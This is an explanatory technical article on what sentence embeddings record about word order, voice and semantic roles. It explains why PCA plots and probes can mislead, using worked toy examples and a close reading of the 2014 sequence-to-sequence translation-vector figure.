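# What sentence vectors record about word order and voice, and what PCA pictures of them can show

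## Sentence vectors, word order, voice and roles

A sentence vector, or sentence embedding, is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a sentence. The list has the same length whether the sentence has three words or thirty, which makes sentences easy to compare, store and pass to other programs. Search systems use sentence vectors to find passages related to a query, and some translation systems of the 2010s translated from a single vector that represented the whole source sentence. The part of the network that computes the vector is called the encoder.

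Training adjusts all the numbers in a sentence vector together, and nobody assigns a meaning, such as the tense of the verb, to any one of them. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment what a vector records about its sentence. In an early answer, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) inferred from a two-dimensional picture that its translation network's vectors were sensitive to word order and "fairly insensitive" to replacing the active voice with the passive. Whether that is true of this network, or of any other, depends a good deal on how the terms in the claim are defined.

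### How encoders make a vector

Encoders generally start from a table that gives each word its own vector. The crudest way to make a sentence vector is to average the vectors of the sentence's words, which produces a bag-of-words vector. Adding the word vectors in a different order doesn't change their average, so a shuffled sentence gets exactly the same vector as the original.

A recurrent network takes the words one at a time and keeps a running state, $h$. At step $t$ it combines the current word's vector $x_t$ with the state left by the previous step:

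$$h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

Here $W$ and $U$ are tables of learned weights, the same at every step, and $f$ squashes each number into a fixed range. In "the lawyer saved the author", "lawyer" enters at step 2 and its contribution passes through $U$ three times before the sentence ends, while "author" enters at step 5 and its contribution never passes through $U$. Swapping the two nouns changes how many times each one's contribution passes through $U$, so the final state, which is the sentence vector, will generally differ.

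Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long inputs, because the influence of an early word can shrink exponentially with the number of steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has a remedy, which Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, set out in full. Each unit gets an internal store $s$, with gates that take values between 0 and 1:

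$$s_t = g_t \odot i_t + s_{t-1} \odot f_t, \qquad h_t = \tanh(s_t) \odot o_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, and $g_t$ is the new material from the current word. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of that material enters the store, the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old store is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the store passes into the state. The network computes all three gates from the current word and the previous state, so what it keeps of "author" can depend on whether "saved" has already appeared.

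The encoder that Sutskever and colleagues built had four layers of 1,000 such units and represented each sentence with 8,000 numbers. A second LSTM, the decoder, then wrote the French translation, with those numbers as its only information about the English. If the translations identify the rescuer correctly more often than chance, the vector must somehow record who the rescuer was.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, instead update the vectors of all tokens (words or pieces of words) over many layers, and each layer mixes information from other positions into a token's vector. This produces one vector per token, so a further step, pooling, has to reduce these to one vector per sentence. There are three common pooling rules. BERT, an influential transformer from 2018, puts a special marker in front of the text, and the marker's final vector can serve as the sentence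 vector. In GPT-style models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the natural choice is the last token's vector, the only one that can depend on the entire sentence. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes a family of models that append an end marker for this purpose. The third rule, mean pooling, averages the token vectors.

None of the three methods has become standard. *Beyond the Final Embedding* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight current embedding models, of which four use the last token and four use an average. Their vectors range from 768 to 4,096 numbers. *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 pooling rules, including one that averages only the tokens in the subject, verb and object.

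Mean pooling differs from a bag of words because the vector a transformer produces for "lawyer" already depends on the rest of the sentence, potentially including whether "lawyer" precedes "saved" or follows "by". Averaging does discard how the token vectors scatter around their mean. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured how often two texts have similar means but different scatter, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is the worst loss. BERT averaged 0.396 over pairs of Wikipedia texts, and three encoders made by training BERT further scored between 0.018 and 0.193. Further training didn't always help, since an encoder made from MiniLM, a smaller model, scored worse than MiniLM itself. The texts were drawn at random and were mostly about unrelated things, so the result is reassuring about topics but doesn't show whether the average separates two sentences made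 of the same words.

The training matters at least as much as the pooling rule. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) measured how closely the similarity of two sentence vectors matched human ratings of the sentences' similarity. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in rank, averaged BERT vectors scored about 55 over seven datasets and BERT's marker vector only 29. A plain average of GloVe word vectors, which take no account of context, scored 61. A BERT encoder reached 75 after further training on sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The last token of a GPT-style model has a similar handicap, because the model is trained to predict the next token, not to summarise the sentence. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) lists the usual remedies: prompting the model to compress the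 sentence into one word, training it further as an embedding model, or reading an intermediate layer, which often works better than the final one. Identifying a sentence vector therefore requires the layer, the pooling rule and the training as well as the model's name.

### Four sentences

The agent of a sentence is whoever acts, and the patient is whoever the action befalls. The grammatical subject can be either. In an active clause with a verb like "save" the subject is the agent, and in the passive it is the patient. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used the sentence "the lawyer saved the author" to illustrate their test materials, and with its passive, its role reversal and the passive of that reversal it makes a compact set:

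| Sentence | Voice | First noun | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | active | lawyer | lawyer | author |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | passive | author | lawyer | author |
| The author saved the lawyer | active | author | author | lawyer |
| The lawyer was saved by the author | passive | lawyer | author | lawyer |

Word order, voice and roles are different properties, but in these sentences any two of them determine the third. Making the first sentence passive while keeping its roles swaps the nouns. Reversing the roles while keeping the active voice also swaps them. The nouns stay in place only when voice and roles change together, as in the last row. No two sentences in the table differ in just one property, so no single comparison between them can show which property changed the vector.

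Other constructions partly separate word order from voice and roles. "It was the author that the lawyer saved" is active and has the lawyer as agent, but still puts the author first. However, it also adds words, as the passive does. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (2018) notes that making a sentence passive changes the form of the verb, inserts "by" and rearranges the rest. Here, both voices use the form "saved", so the passive adds only "was" and "by", increasing the sentence from five words to seven.

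Let $S$ be the sum of the vectors of "the" (twice), "lawyer", "saved" and "author". Both active sentences have the bag-of-words vector $S/5$. Both passives have $(S + \text{was} + \text{by})/7$, which lies two-sevenths of the way from the active vector to the average of "was" and "by". The four sentences therefore share two vectors, one per voice. The vector changes with voice, which doesn't affect the event, but stays the same when the lawyer and the author swap roles. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (2018) used this limitation to build a test, swapping subject and object in ordinary sentences to make pairs that are plainly different to a person but almost identical to any model that ignores structure.

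Lawyers and authors are suitable because either could save the other. In "the ball was kicked by the boy", an example from Denning and colleagues, a reader can identify the kicker by common sense, without grammar. An encoder could get such sentences right from the words alone.

### Sensitive and invariant

Claims that a vector is sensitive or invariant to something are claims about distance. The usual measure in this field is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

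$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. If all vectors are first scaled to length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two of them is $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so cosine and distance rank pairs by closeness in the same order.

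An encoder is strictly invariant to a change, such as active to passive, if the distance between each sentence's vector and that of its changed version, averaged over many sentences, is zero. Hardly any encoder other than a bag of words will be strictly invariant to anything, so in practice "invariant" has to mean that the average is small relative to some reference distance. One candidate is the typical distance between unrelated sentences, but nearly every one-word edit looks negligible by that standard, since the two versions still share their topic and most of their vocabulary. The distance that some other minimal change produces is a more informative reference. For the four sentences, the comparison is whether "the lawyer saved the author" lies nearer to its passive or to its role reversal.

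Changing a sentence from active to passive also changes its word order, so a vector that responded to word order itself would change too. The claim that sentence vectors are "sensitive to word order and invariant to voice" is therefore consistent only if it is about roles. On that reading, a new word order changes the vector when it alters who did what to whom, and hardly changes it otherwise.

Distances can also mislead when a few of the numbers in every vector are very large, because those numbers dominate the cosine whatever the sentence. Denning and colleagues therefore rescaled each number using its average and spread over a large set of sentences before making any comparisons.

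### Probes, and three meanings of "encode"

Researchers use probes to look for information that distances between vectors may not show. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a sentence from its vector, then tested on sentences left out of the training. A linear probe for voice learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and classifies a sentence with vector $v$ as passive whenever $w \cdot v + b$ is positive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts linear probes with probes that have hidden layers, which can recover a property that is encoded nonlinearly.

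A probe for voice would do well even on bag-of-words vectors, by detecting "was" and "by", though it would probably mistake the active sentence "the lawyer was waiting by the door" for a passive. But a probe for the agent cannot beat chance on bag-of-words vectors if every sentence comes with its role reversal, because the two have the same vector and opposite answers. This is why a property counts as decodable when a probe predicts it better than suitable baselines allow. The choice of baselines is open to argument. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018) points out that an averaged vector also loses some information about which words were present, so an encoder may beat it just by preserving more of that information.

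"The vector encodes voice" may mean only that voice is decodable, or it may mean that voice is also prominent, accounting for a large part of the distances between vectors. A property can be decodable without being prominent. Suppose a change of voice moves every vector by 10 units in one direction, a role reversal moves it by 1 unit at right angles to that, and everything else adds a scatter of about 0.1. A probe can then recover the roles almost without error, even though in a balanced set of sentences they account for only about 1% of the total spread and voice accounts for nearly all the rest.

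Real networks show the same gap. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, trained probes on a speech model and recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They warn that these accuracies don't establish which of the two matters more in the vectors. To find out, they predicted the vectors from the properties and measured how much worse the predictions got when they left one property out. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, used cosines to show that the model Electra's averaged vector and marker vector for a sentence are almost at right angles, but probes do about equally well on both across tasks in morphology, syntax and semantics. This may be partly because adding one fixed vector to every sentence vector can change the cosines enormously, while a linear probe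 can compensate by adjusting its constant.

In the strongest sense of "encode", a vector encodes a property only if the model uses it, so that changing that part of the vector changes the output accordingly. A probe cannot establish this, since the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later step, but intervening on the vector tests it directly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with making the point explicit in 2021, when they removed the information a probe relied on and found that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the property matters to the model's task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in an image network that counts objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the network's state that stood for the objects flipped the answer, although probes found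 little there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

A network can also use a feature that explains little of the variance in its vectors. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two features of its input, one simple and one complicated, and did so correctly on new data. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one around 5%.

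Some systems can make good use of a property that accounts for little of the spread among sentence vectors, and others can't. A search system that ranks passages by cosine similarity can use a property only to the extent that it changes the cosine, so a faint trace of who saved whom is nearly useless to it, however well a probe can read that trace. A translation decoder applies its own learned weights to the vector, so it can amplify a direction that carries 1% of the spread and use it to structure the whole French sentence.

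## How principal component analysis turns sentence vectors into a picture

A page has two dimensions, so plotting sentence vectors means discarding nearly all the directions in which they differ. Principal component analysis, or PCA, chooses which directions to keep by variance alone, so a direction that carries only 1% of the spread among the vectors will rarely show up in the picture. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace the method to the statisticians Pearson and Hotelling, whose papers long predate computers fast enough to apply it to large datasets.

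### The calculation

Take $n$ sentences with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, each a list of $d$ numbers. The calculation starts by subtracting their mean:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i, \qquad c_i = v_i - \bar v$$

This moves the centre of the cloud of points to zero and removes whatever all the vectors have in common. The distances between sentences stay the same.

The centred vectors then go into a $d \times d$ table, the covariance matrix:

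$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i c_i^\top$$

The entry of $S$ in row $j$ and column $k$ is the average, over all the sentences, of the $j$th centred number times the $k$th. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual numbers. A positive entry off the diagonal means that the two numbers tend to be above their averages in the same sentences. For vectors of 8,000 numbers, like those of the 2014 translation network, $S$ has 64 million entries. Software usually avoids building it by applying a factorisation called the singular value decomposition directly to the centred vectors, which gives the same components.

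Let $a$ be any direction, written as a vector of length 1. Sentence $i$ lies at position $c_i \cdot a$ along it, and the variance of these positions is $a^\top S a$. The first principal component is the direction that makes this variance as large as possible. The length of $a$ has to stay fixed, because doubling it would quadruple the variance without changing the direction. To maximise under that constraint, set the derivative of $a^\top S a - \lambda(a^\top a - 1)$ to zero, which gives

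$$S a = \lambda a$$

A direction that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of $S$, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by $a^\top$ gives $a^\top S a = \lambda$, so the eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector $a_1$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$. Among directions at right angles to $a_1$, the best is the eigenvector $a_2$ with the next largest eigenvalue, and so on.

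The plot puts sentence $i$ at the point $(c_i \cdot a_1,\; c_i \cdot a_2)$. The explained variance of component $k$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

The denominator equals the sum of the variances of the original $d$ numbers, so this is a share of the total spread, and the shares of the two plotted components can be added. (Some software divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when it computes $S$. That changes every eigenvalue by the same factor and leaves the shares alone.)

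An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so left and right mean nothing in a PCA plot, and two programs may draw mirror images of the same data. Distances in the plot need some care as well. The plot is a perpendicular shadow of the points on a plane, and a shadow can bring two points together but can't push them apart. If two sentences are far apart in the plot, their vectors are at least that far apart. If they coincide, their vectors may still differ along any of the directions left out. (Maps made with t-SNE or UMAP, which bend the cloud to flatten it, don't offer even this one-sided guarantee.)

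PCA works from the vectors alone, without reference to what the sentences mean or how they are labelled. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, ran PCA on the word vectors of 28 literary and scientific texts, one text at a time. They point out that shuffling a text's words leaves its components unchanged, since the sums run over the same vectors. To find out what a component was about, they had to look at the words at its two ends. A researcher who colours active sentences red and passive ones blue adds the colours after the axes are fixed.

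### Eight sentences

Suppose an imaginary encoder responds to three things: who the agent is, where a place phrase stands, and the voice. Each moves the vector along its own axis, and the three axes are perpendicular. Crossing the factors gives eight sentences:

| Sentence | Agent | Place | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author at the lake | +3 | +2 | +0.5 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer at the lake | +3 | +2 | −0.5 |
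| At the lake, the lawyer saved the author | +3 | −2 | +0.5 |
| At the lake, the author was saved by the lawyer | +3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| The author saved the lawyer at the lake | −3 | +2 | +0.5 |
| The lawyer was saved by the author at the lake | −3 | +2 | −0.5 |
| At the lake, the author saved the lawyer | −3 | −2 | +0.5 |
| At the lake, the lawyer was saved by the author | −3 | −2 | −0.5 |

Every column averages to zero, so there is no mean to subtract. The variance on the agent axis is the average of eight squares, all equal to 9. On the place axis it is 4 and on the voice axis 0.25. The covariances vanish: agent times place, for instance, is +6 in four sentences and −6 in the other four. In these axes the covariance matrix is

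$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The total spread is 13.25. Agent accounts for 67.9% of it, place for 30.2% and voice for 1.9%, so the plot shows agent against place and keeps 98.1% of it.

But the plot has only four visible points, the corners of a rectangle six units wide and four high. At each corner, an active sentence and its passive version share the same point. Anyone looking at this plot would conclude that the encoder ignores voice, but a linear probe can identify voice perfectly just by checking whether the third coordinate is positive. The probe would keep working on new sentences as long as nothing else moved their vectors by half a unit or more along that axis.

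A change of voice moves the vector by 1 unit and a change of agent moves it by 6, so the encoder records voice but is nearly invariant to it compared with role reversal. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the variance as a common, though subjective, standard for how many components to keep. This plot keeps far more than that but completely loses one of the three properties, because a high percentage limits only the total variance lost, and a property that accounts for little of the variance can be lost entirely.

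### Different sentences, different axes

If we drop the four sentences in which the author does the saving, the agent is the same in all the rest, so subtracting the mean removes it. The remaining variances are 4 for place and 0.25 for voice, or 94.1% and 5.9% of the total. Voice is now the second axis, and the active and passive sentences occupy separate points, even though the encoder and the four remaining vectors haven't changed. Plotting software often exaggerates the separation by stretching each axis to fill the frame, which turns a 4-by-1 rectangle into a square and makes voice look as important as place.

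A worse choice is to keep the four sentences that begin with the lawyer, ignoring any opening place phrase. The lawyer is the agent in the active sentences and the author is the agent in the passive ones, so agent and voice always change together. PCA merges them into one direction with variance 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. Place supplies the other direction, and the plot keeps 100% of the spread. Active and passive sentences fall on opposite sides, about 6.1 units apart. The separation looks striking when the points are coloured by voice, but voice contributes only 2.7% of the variance on that axis, and the agent contributes the rest.

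Bedratyuk (2026), in *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, built real sentences on the same plan. Each of three templates had four gaps, with 18 interchangeable words or phrases for each gap, and a fixed encoder turned every sentence into 768 numbers. Covering 90% of the variance took 10 to 12 components when one gap varied, 16 to 22 when two varied, 25 to 31 when three varied, and 36 or 37 when all four varied, which produced 104,976 sentences per template. The number of components needed therefore depends partly on which sentences are included. Bedratyuk also found that curved surfaces fitted the sentence vectors better than flat ones, including for sentences held out from the fitting. The paper's three-component pictures were only illustrations; the measurements used the larger sets of components.

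### Rescaling the numbers first

Some analysts divide each centred number by its standard deviation before running PCA, so that every number has variance 1. The covariance matrix then becomes a correlation matrix. Jolliffe and Cadima say this is common practice when the variables have different units, because otherwise switching from metres to millimetres would change the components. Rescaling may make little difference when the units and variances are similar. In their example of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each, two components explain 95.5% of the variance without rescaling and 93.7% with it.

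The numbers in a sentence vector have no units, but a few can be very large. These can dominate a cosine similarity, and if they vary from sentence to sentence, they can also dominate the leading principal components. Rescaling the numbers prevents this, but it also changes which properties stand out, depending on how each property is spread across the numbers.

The eight sentences show both possibilities. If an encoder stores agent, place and voice in one number each, rescaling gives all three numbers a variance of 1. Each then explains a third of the spread, so no plane is better than any other, and the plot may show voice but not agent. Suppose a second encoder instead stores the sum of agent and voice in one number and their difference in another, both divided by $\sqrt{2}$ to keep all distances the same. Both numbers have variance 4.625, so rescaling shrinks them equally. Agent then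 explains 64.9% of the spread, place 33.3% and voice 1.8%, so voice remains as invisible in the plot as it was before rescaling. Without rescaling, the two encoders' PCA plots would be identical, because both encoders place the eight sentences at the same distances from one another.

### Few sentences, many dimensions

Centred vectors add up to zero, so any $n-1$ of them determine the last, and $n$ points span at most $n-1$ dimensions however many entries each vector has. Two sentences always lie on a line. Three always lie in a plane, so a two-dimensional PCA plot of any three sentences explains 100% of the variance, whatever the encoder. The eight sentences in the table could span seven dimensions, but they span only three because each factor shifts the vector by the same amount whatever the values of the other two. In a real encoder, the effect of the passive might depend on who the agent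 is, and such interactions could fill the other four dimensions.

The limit affects larger samples too. In *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, Stolte and Fetzer (2026) represented each of several hundred synthetic medical conversations by the average of its 1,024-dimensional sentence vectors. For the main part of their collection, 34 components covered 90% of the variance in samples of 51 conversations, but 139 were needed for all 401. They therefore compare such counts only between samples of equal size. Explained variance needs the same caution, because with fewer points the total variance is divided among fewer directions.

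Two principal components can explain 40% of the variance in six points even when no point is closer to one neighbour than to another. For example, the points (1,0,0,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0,0,0) and so on are all $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Their covariance matrix has 5/36 on the diagonal and −1/36 everywhere else. Any direction whose entries sum to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/6, and five such directions can be at right angles to each other. The remaining direction, with six equal entries, has eigenvalue 0. Each of the five components with equal eigenvalues therefore explains 20% of the variance, and two explain 40%.

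This holds for every set of equidistant points. Abramson and Goldstein prove in *A Statistical Characterization of Regular Simplices* that $n$ such points have the same variance in each of their $n-1$ dimensions, so any two components explain $2/(n-1)$ of the total.

The resulting plot can look organised. All planes through the five dimensions capture the same amount of variance, so the program's choice among them is arbitrary. One possible choice has the axes $(1,1,1,-1,-1,-1)/\sqrt{6}$ and $(1,-1,0,1,-1,0)/2$. It puts the first three points in a column on the right and the last three in a column on the left, which looks like two clusters. There are ten ways to divide six points into two groups of three, and for each of them some equally good plane displays that division.

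A handful of random points in a space of many dimensions are nearly equidistant. According to Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005), in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data*, two vectors of $d$ independent standard normal numbers lie about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, with a deviation that doesn't grow with $d$. For $d = 8{,}000$, that distance is 126.5, give or take about 1. They drew sets of three random points in 2, 20, 200 and 20,000 dimensions, and the triangles went from irregular to almost perfectly equilateral as the number of dimensions rose.

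Their result requires the numbers in a vector to be only weakly dependent on one another, but in sentence vectors they are often correlated. Stolte and Fetzer measure this with the participation ratio $(\sum \lambda_k)^2 / \sum \lambda_k^2$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th principal component. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and $m$ if it is spread evenly over $m$ directions. Over all 452 conversations it was 31.1, out of a possible 451. For normally distributed points, a ratio of 31 would make the distance between pairs vary by about 13% around its average. The points in a small unstructured sample would then be only roughly equidistant, and the first two components would explain more than $2/(n-1)$ of the variance, because the variances are unequal and PCA picks the largest. A plot of six sentences that explains half the variance is therefore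 hardly evidence of structure by itself.

### Elman's network and a recent example

PCA pictures of language networks predate the 2014 picture of translation vectors. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The grammar had 23 items, including eight common nouns, two names, verbs, "who" and a full stop.

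The network's state had 70 numbers. After training, Elman ran the training sentences through the network, saved the state after every word and computed the principal components of these states. He then used a few test sentences to trace how the state changed along chosen components, word by word.

The second component reflected whether the main subject was singular or plural. "Boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" took separate paths from the first noun through the relative clause and met at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer matters for prediction. In the plane of components 1 and 3, a verb's position depended on whether it requires, allows or excludes an object. Component 4 separated nouns from verbs. On components 1 and 11, each embedded relative clause repeated the path of the main clause in a shifted position. This pattern degraded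 after about three levels of embedding.

A plot of the first two components would have missed a good part of this. Elman's procedure also had the advantage of taking its axes from the large training set rather than from the few sentences plotted. But Elman could choose which components to plot, and 70 components make 2,415 pairs. A search through that many will probably turn up some pattern in any four sentences. Elman partly addresses this by reporting that the path for relative clauses was the same in all sentences of the same grammatical form. He also warns that PCA is linear, while later steps of a network may combine the components nonlinearly. Some distinctions in the plots had no evident use. For example, when a sentence had two successive relative clauses, the network's states differed between them, although predicting the next word didn't require it.

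In *Light or Full Verb?*, Franzon, Rosàs Gómez and Wanner (2026) used PCA to compare phrases such as "receive attention", where the verb contributes little meaning, with phrases such as "receive a package", where it has its full sense. Their plot shows 5,000 active sentences with "receive", processed by the small language model gemma-3-270m. Each point is the average of the vectors for the object's tokens at layer 15, not a vector for the whole sentence. The two kinds of phrase form clearly distinct regions, and the two plotted components explain 26.6% and 9.0% of the variance. For their cluster analysis, they kept 50 components, which together explain 96.7%.

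With 5,000 points, 35.6% is far more than equidistant points would give, so the plot reflects structure. The kind of structure is harder to identify because the two regions contain different nouns, 20 for each kind of phrase. Across Franzon and colleagues' English materials, the objects of full verbs averaged 4.82 on a five-point scale of concreteness, while the objects of the less meaningful verbs averaged 3.00. Franzon and colleagues accept that concreteness is an important part of the difference. They argue that it can't be all of it, since some of the less meaningful verbs' objects are concrete too and the clusters in some layers match the two kinds of phrase perfectly. But the four sentences in which agent and voice always changed together also separated perfectly, and that plot couldn't show how much each contributed either.

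## The 2014 picture of translation vectors

The picture that Sutskever and colleagues published in 2014 has twelve points, one for each phrase, split evenly between two panels. Only two of the phrases are passive. Franzon and colleagues' picture has 5,000 points. The 2014 paper is mainly about translation quality and gives the picture a caption and four sentences of text, but the abstract also includes the conclusion about word order and voice.

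### The network and its training

Sutskever and colleagues trained their network on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences, adjusting its weights to raise the probability it assigned to the correct French. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. A combination of five networks scored 34.8, while a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.3. BLEU is a weak test of whether a translation preserves who did what to whom, though, because a translation that swaps the rescuer and the rescued still contains all the right words and many of the right short sequences.

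The encoder read the English backwards, so "the lawyer saved the author" entered as "author the saved lawyer the", while the decoder wrote the French in its normal order. Suppose a three-word sentence $a, b, c$ has the translation $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$. In normal order the network processes $a, b, c, \alpha, \beta, \gamma$, and every word is three steps from its translation. With the source reversed it processes $c, b, a, \alpha, \beta, \gamma$, so $a$ is one step from its translation, $b$ is three and $c$ is five. The average is still three, but training can now start from the words that are close to their translations. Reversal raised a single network's BLEU score from about 26 to 30.6. It also meant that the encoder read the first English word last, so that word passes through the fewest steps before the sentence vector is complete.

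Sutskever and colleagues argue that because a translation is roughly a paraphrase of its source, training on translation should bring the vectors of sentences with similar meanings together and move those of sentences with different meanings apart. This outcome is likely but not guaranteed. Training rewards only the probability of the French sentence, so two paraphrases can have distant vectors without penalty as long as the decoder turns both into good French.

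Training on translation can even favour vectors that record voice. "The author was saved by the lawyer" can be translated almost word for word into French, as "l'auteur a été sauvé par l'avocat". If human translators often do this, the decoder will predict their French better when the vector records that the English was passive. But "I was given a card by her" can't be translated this way, because the recipient can't be the subject of a passive with "donner" ("give"). A translator has to write the equivalent of "she gave me a card", "a card was given to me by her" or "I received a card from her". Both passives in the 2014 picture are of this type, so they are a favourable case for the claim about voice, and ordinary passives might have given a different result.

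### The twelve phrases

The first panel shows "John admires Mary", "John is in love with Mary", "John respects Mary" and the same three phrases with the names swapped. All six are in the active voice, including the two with "is in love with". The phrases form two clusters, one for John's feelings about Mary and one for Mary's feelings about John.

Each phrase has exactly the same words as its reversal, so a bag-of-words encoder would produce three points here instead of six. The vectors must therefore depend on word order. It is less certain what they record about that order, because in all six phrases the first name is also the grammatical subject and the person who has the feeling. An encoder that recorded only which name came first would produce the same two clusters.

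The second panel is more informative:

| Phrase | Giver | Subject | First word | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gave me a card in the garden | she | she | she | active |
| In the garden, she gave me a card | she | she | in | active |
| I was given a card by her in the garden | she | I | I | passive |
| I gave her a card in the garden | I | I | I | active |
| In the garden, I gave her a card | I | I | in | active |
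| She was given a card by me in the garden | I | she | she | passive |

Strictly speaking, the card is the patient in all six sentences, and the reversal swaps the giver and the recipient. The first three rows form one cluster and the last three form the other, which matches the giver column and none of the others. Grouping by grammatical subject would put each passive in the opposite cluster, and grouping by first word would produce three pairs.

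Moving "in the garden" to the front of the sentence shifts three words past the whole clause. This changes the word order more than swapping two names does, yet the sentence stays in its cluster. That supports reading "sensitive to word order" as a claim about roles, meaning who does what to whom.

In their caption, Sutskever and colleagues write that the meaning of the phrases is "primarily a function of word order", which would be hard to capture with a bag-of-words model. This is true of the phrases about John and Mary, but not of the card phrases. English pronouns change form with their grammatical function, so "She gave me a card" and "I gave her a card" contain different words, and a bag-of-words model would represent them differently. So the evidence on word order alone comes from the first panel, while all the evidence on voice comes from the second.

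### What a bag of words would draw

The pronoun forms might seem to weaken the second panel, since an encoder could use them to separate the active phrases without any grasp of order. But they make the passives harder to place. Suppose every word has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and compare "I was given a card by her in the garden" with three other phrases:

| Compared with | Event | Shared words | Cosine |
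|---|---|---|---|
| She gave me a card in the garden | same | 5 | 0.56 |
| I gave her a card in the garden | reversed | 7 | 0.78 |
| She was given a card by me in the garden | reversed | 8 | 0.80 |

The passive is most similar to the two phrases with the opposite meaning and least similar to its own paraphrase. If the comma is ignored, a PCA plot of the six bag-of-words vectors would keep 100% of the variance, with 56% on an axis for the pronoun forms and 44% on an axis for voice. It would show only four points, because each phrase that opens with "in the garden" has the same vector as the version that ends with it. Active and passive phrases with the same giver would be at diagonally opposite corners.

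No straight line can separate the two meanings in such a plot, and the same is true for any choice of word vectors. Let $a_{\text{she}}$ and $p_{\text{she}}$ be the bag-of-words vectors of the active and passive phrases in which she is the giver and "in the garden" comes last, and $a_{\text{I}}$ and $p_{\text{I}}$ the corresponding vectors when I am the giver. The active phrases have eight words and the passives ten, so

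$$\tfrac{4}{9}\,a_{\text{she}} + \tfrac{5}{9}\,p_{\text{she}} = \tfrac{4}{9}\,a_{\text{I}} + \tfrac{5}{9}\,p_{\text{I}}$$

Both sides contain the same word occurrences, each with a weight of 1/18, so they are equal. The left side is a point on the segment between the two phrases in which she gives the card, and the right side is a point on the segment between the two in which I give it. The segments therefore cross, and neither a line in the plot nor a linear probe on the full vectors can separate the two pairs of phrases.

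Sutskever and colleagues' network did separate them, so it must have combined the pronouns with "gave", "was given" and "by" in a way that an average can't. This makes the card panel better evidence than its caption suggests.

### How easily six points split in two

A bag of words is one rival explanation, and chance is another. If the six positions in a panel had nothing to do with meaning, how often would a straight line still separate the three phrases with one meaning from the three with the other?

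Six phrases can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, but a straight line can produce only some of these divisions. If the points are the corners of a convex hexagon, numbered in order, a line can produce three of them, by separating 1, 2 and 3 from the rest, or 2, 3 and 4, or 3, 4 and 5. If three of the points form a small triangle in the middle of a large one, pointing the same way, the number rises to six.

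These are the two extremes. Khovanova and Yang (2012), in *Halving Lines and Their Underlying Graphs*, study lines that pass through two points and leave equal numbers of the other points on either side. These lines correspond one to one with the ways a line can divide the points equally. For six points, no three on a line, there are at least three such lines, and every number from three to the maximum occurs in some arrangement. Eppstein (1992), in *Sets of Points with Many Halving Lines*, gives the maximum as six, citing an exhaustive computer search.

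If positions are unrelated to meaning, each of the ten divisions is equally likely to be the one that matches meaning, so a line will separate the meanings between 30% and 60% of the time, depending on the arrangement of the points. If the two panels are independent, the chance that both separate the meanings by luck is between 9% and 36%. Separability is even weaker evidence in the full space, because six vectors with thousands of entries will almost always span five dimensions, and a linear classifier can then separate any division of them.

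The published picture has more to it than a line between two groups. The phrases form clusters, which random points do less often than they fall on the correct sides of a line. Sutskever and colleagues also point out that the two clusters have similar internal structure. If the three phrases in each cluster fell in random order along some direction fixed in advance, the two orders would match only one time in six. (The odds are better for someone who looks for a match in any direction after seeing the plot.)

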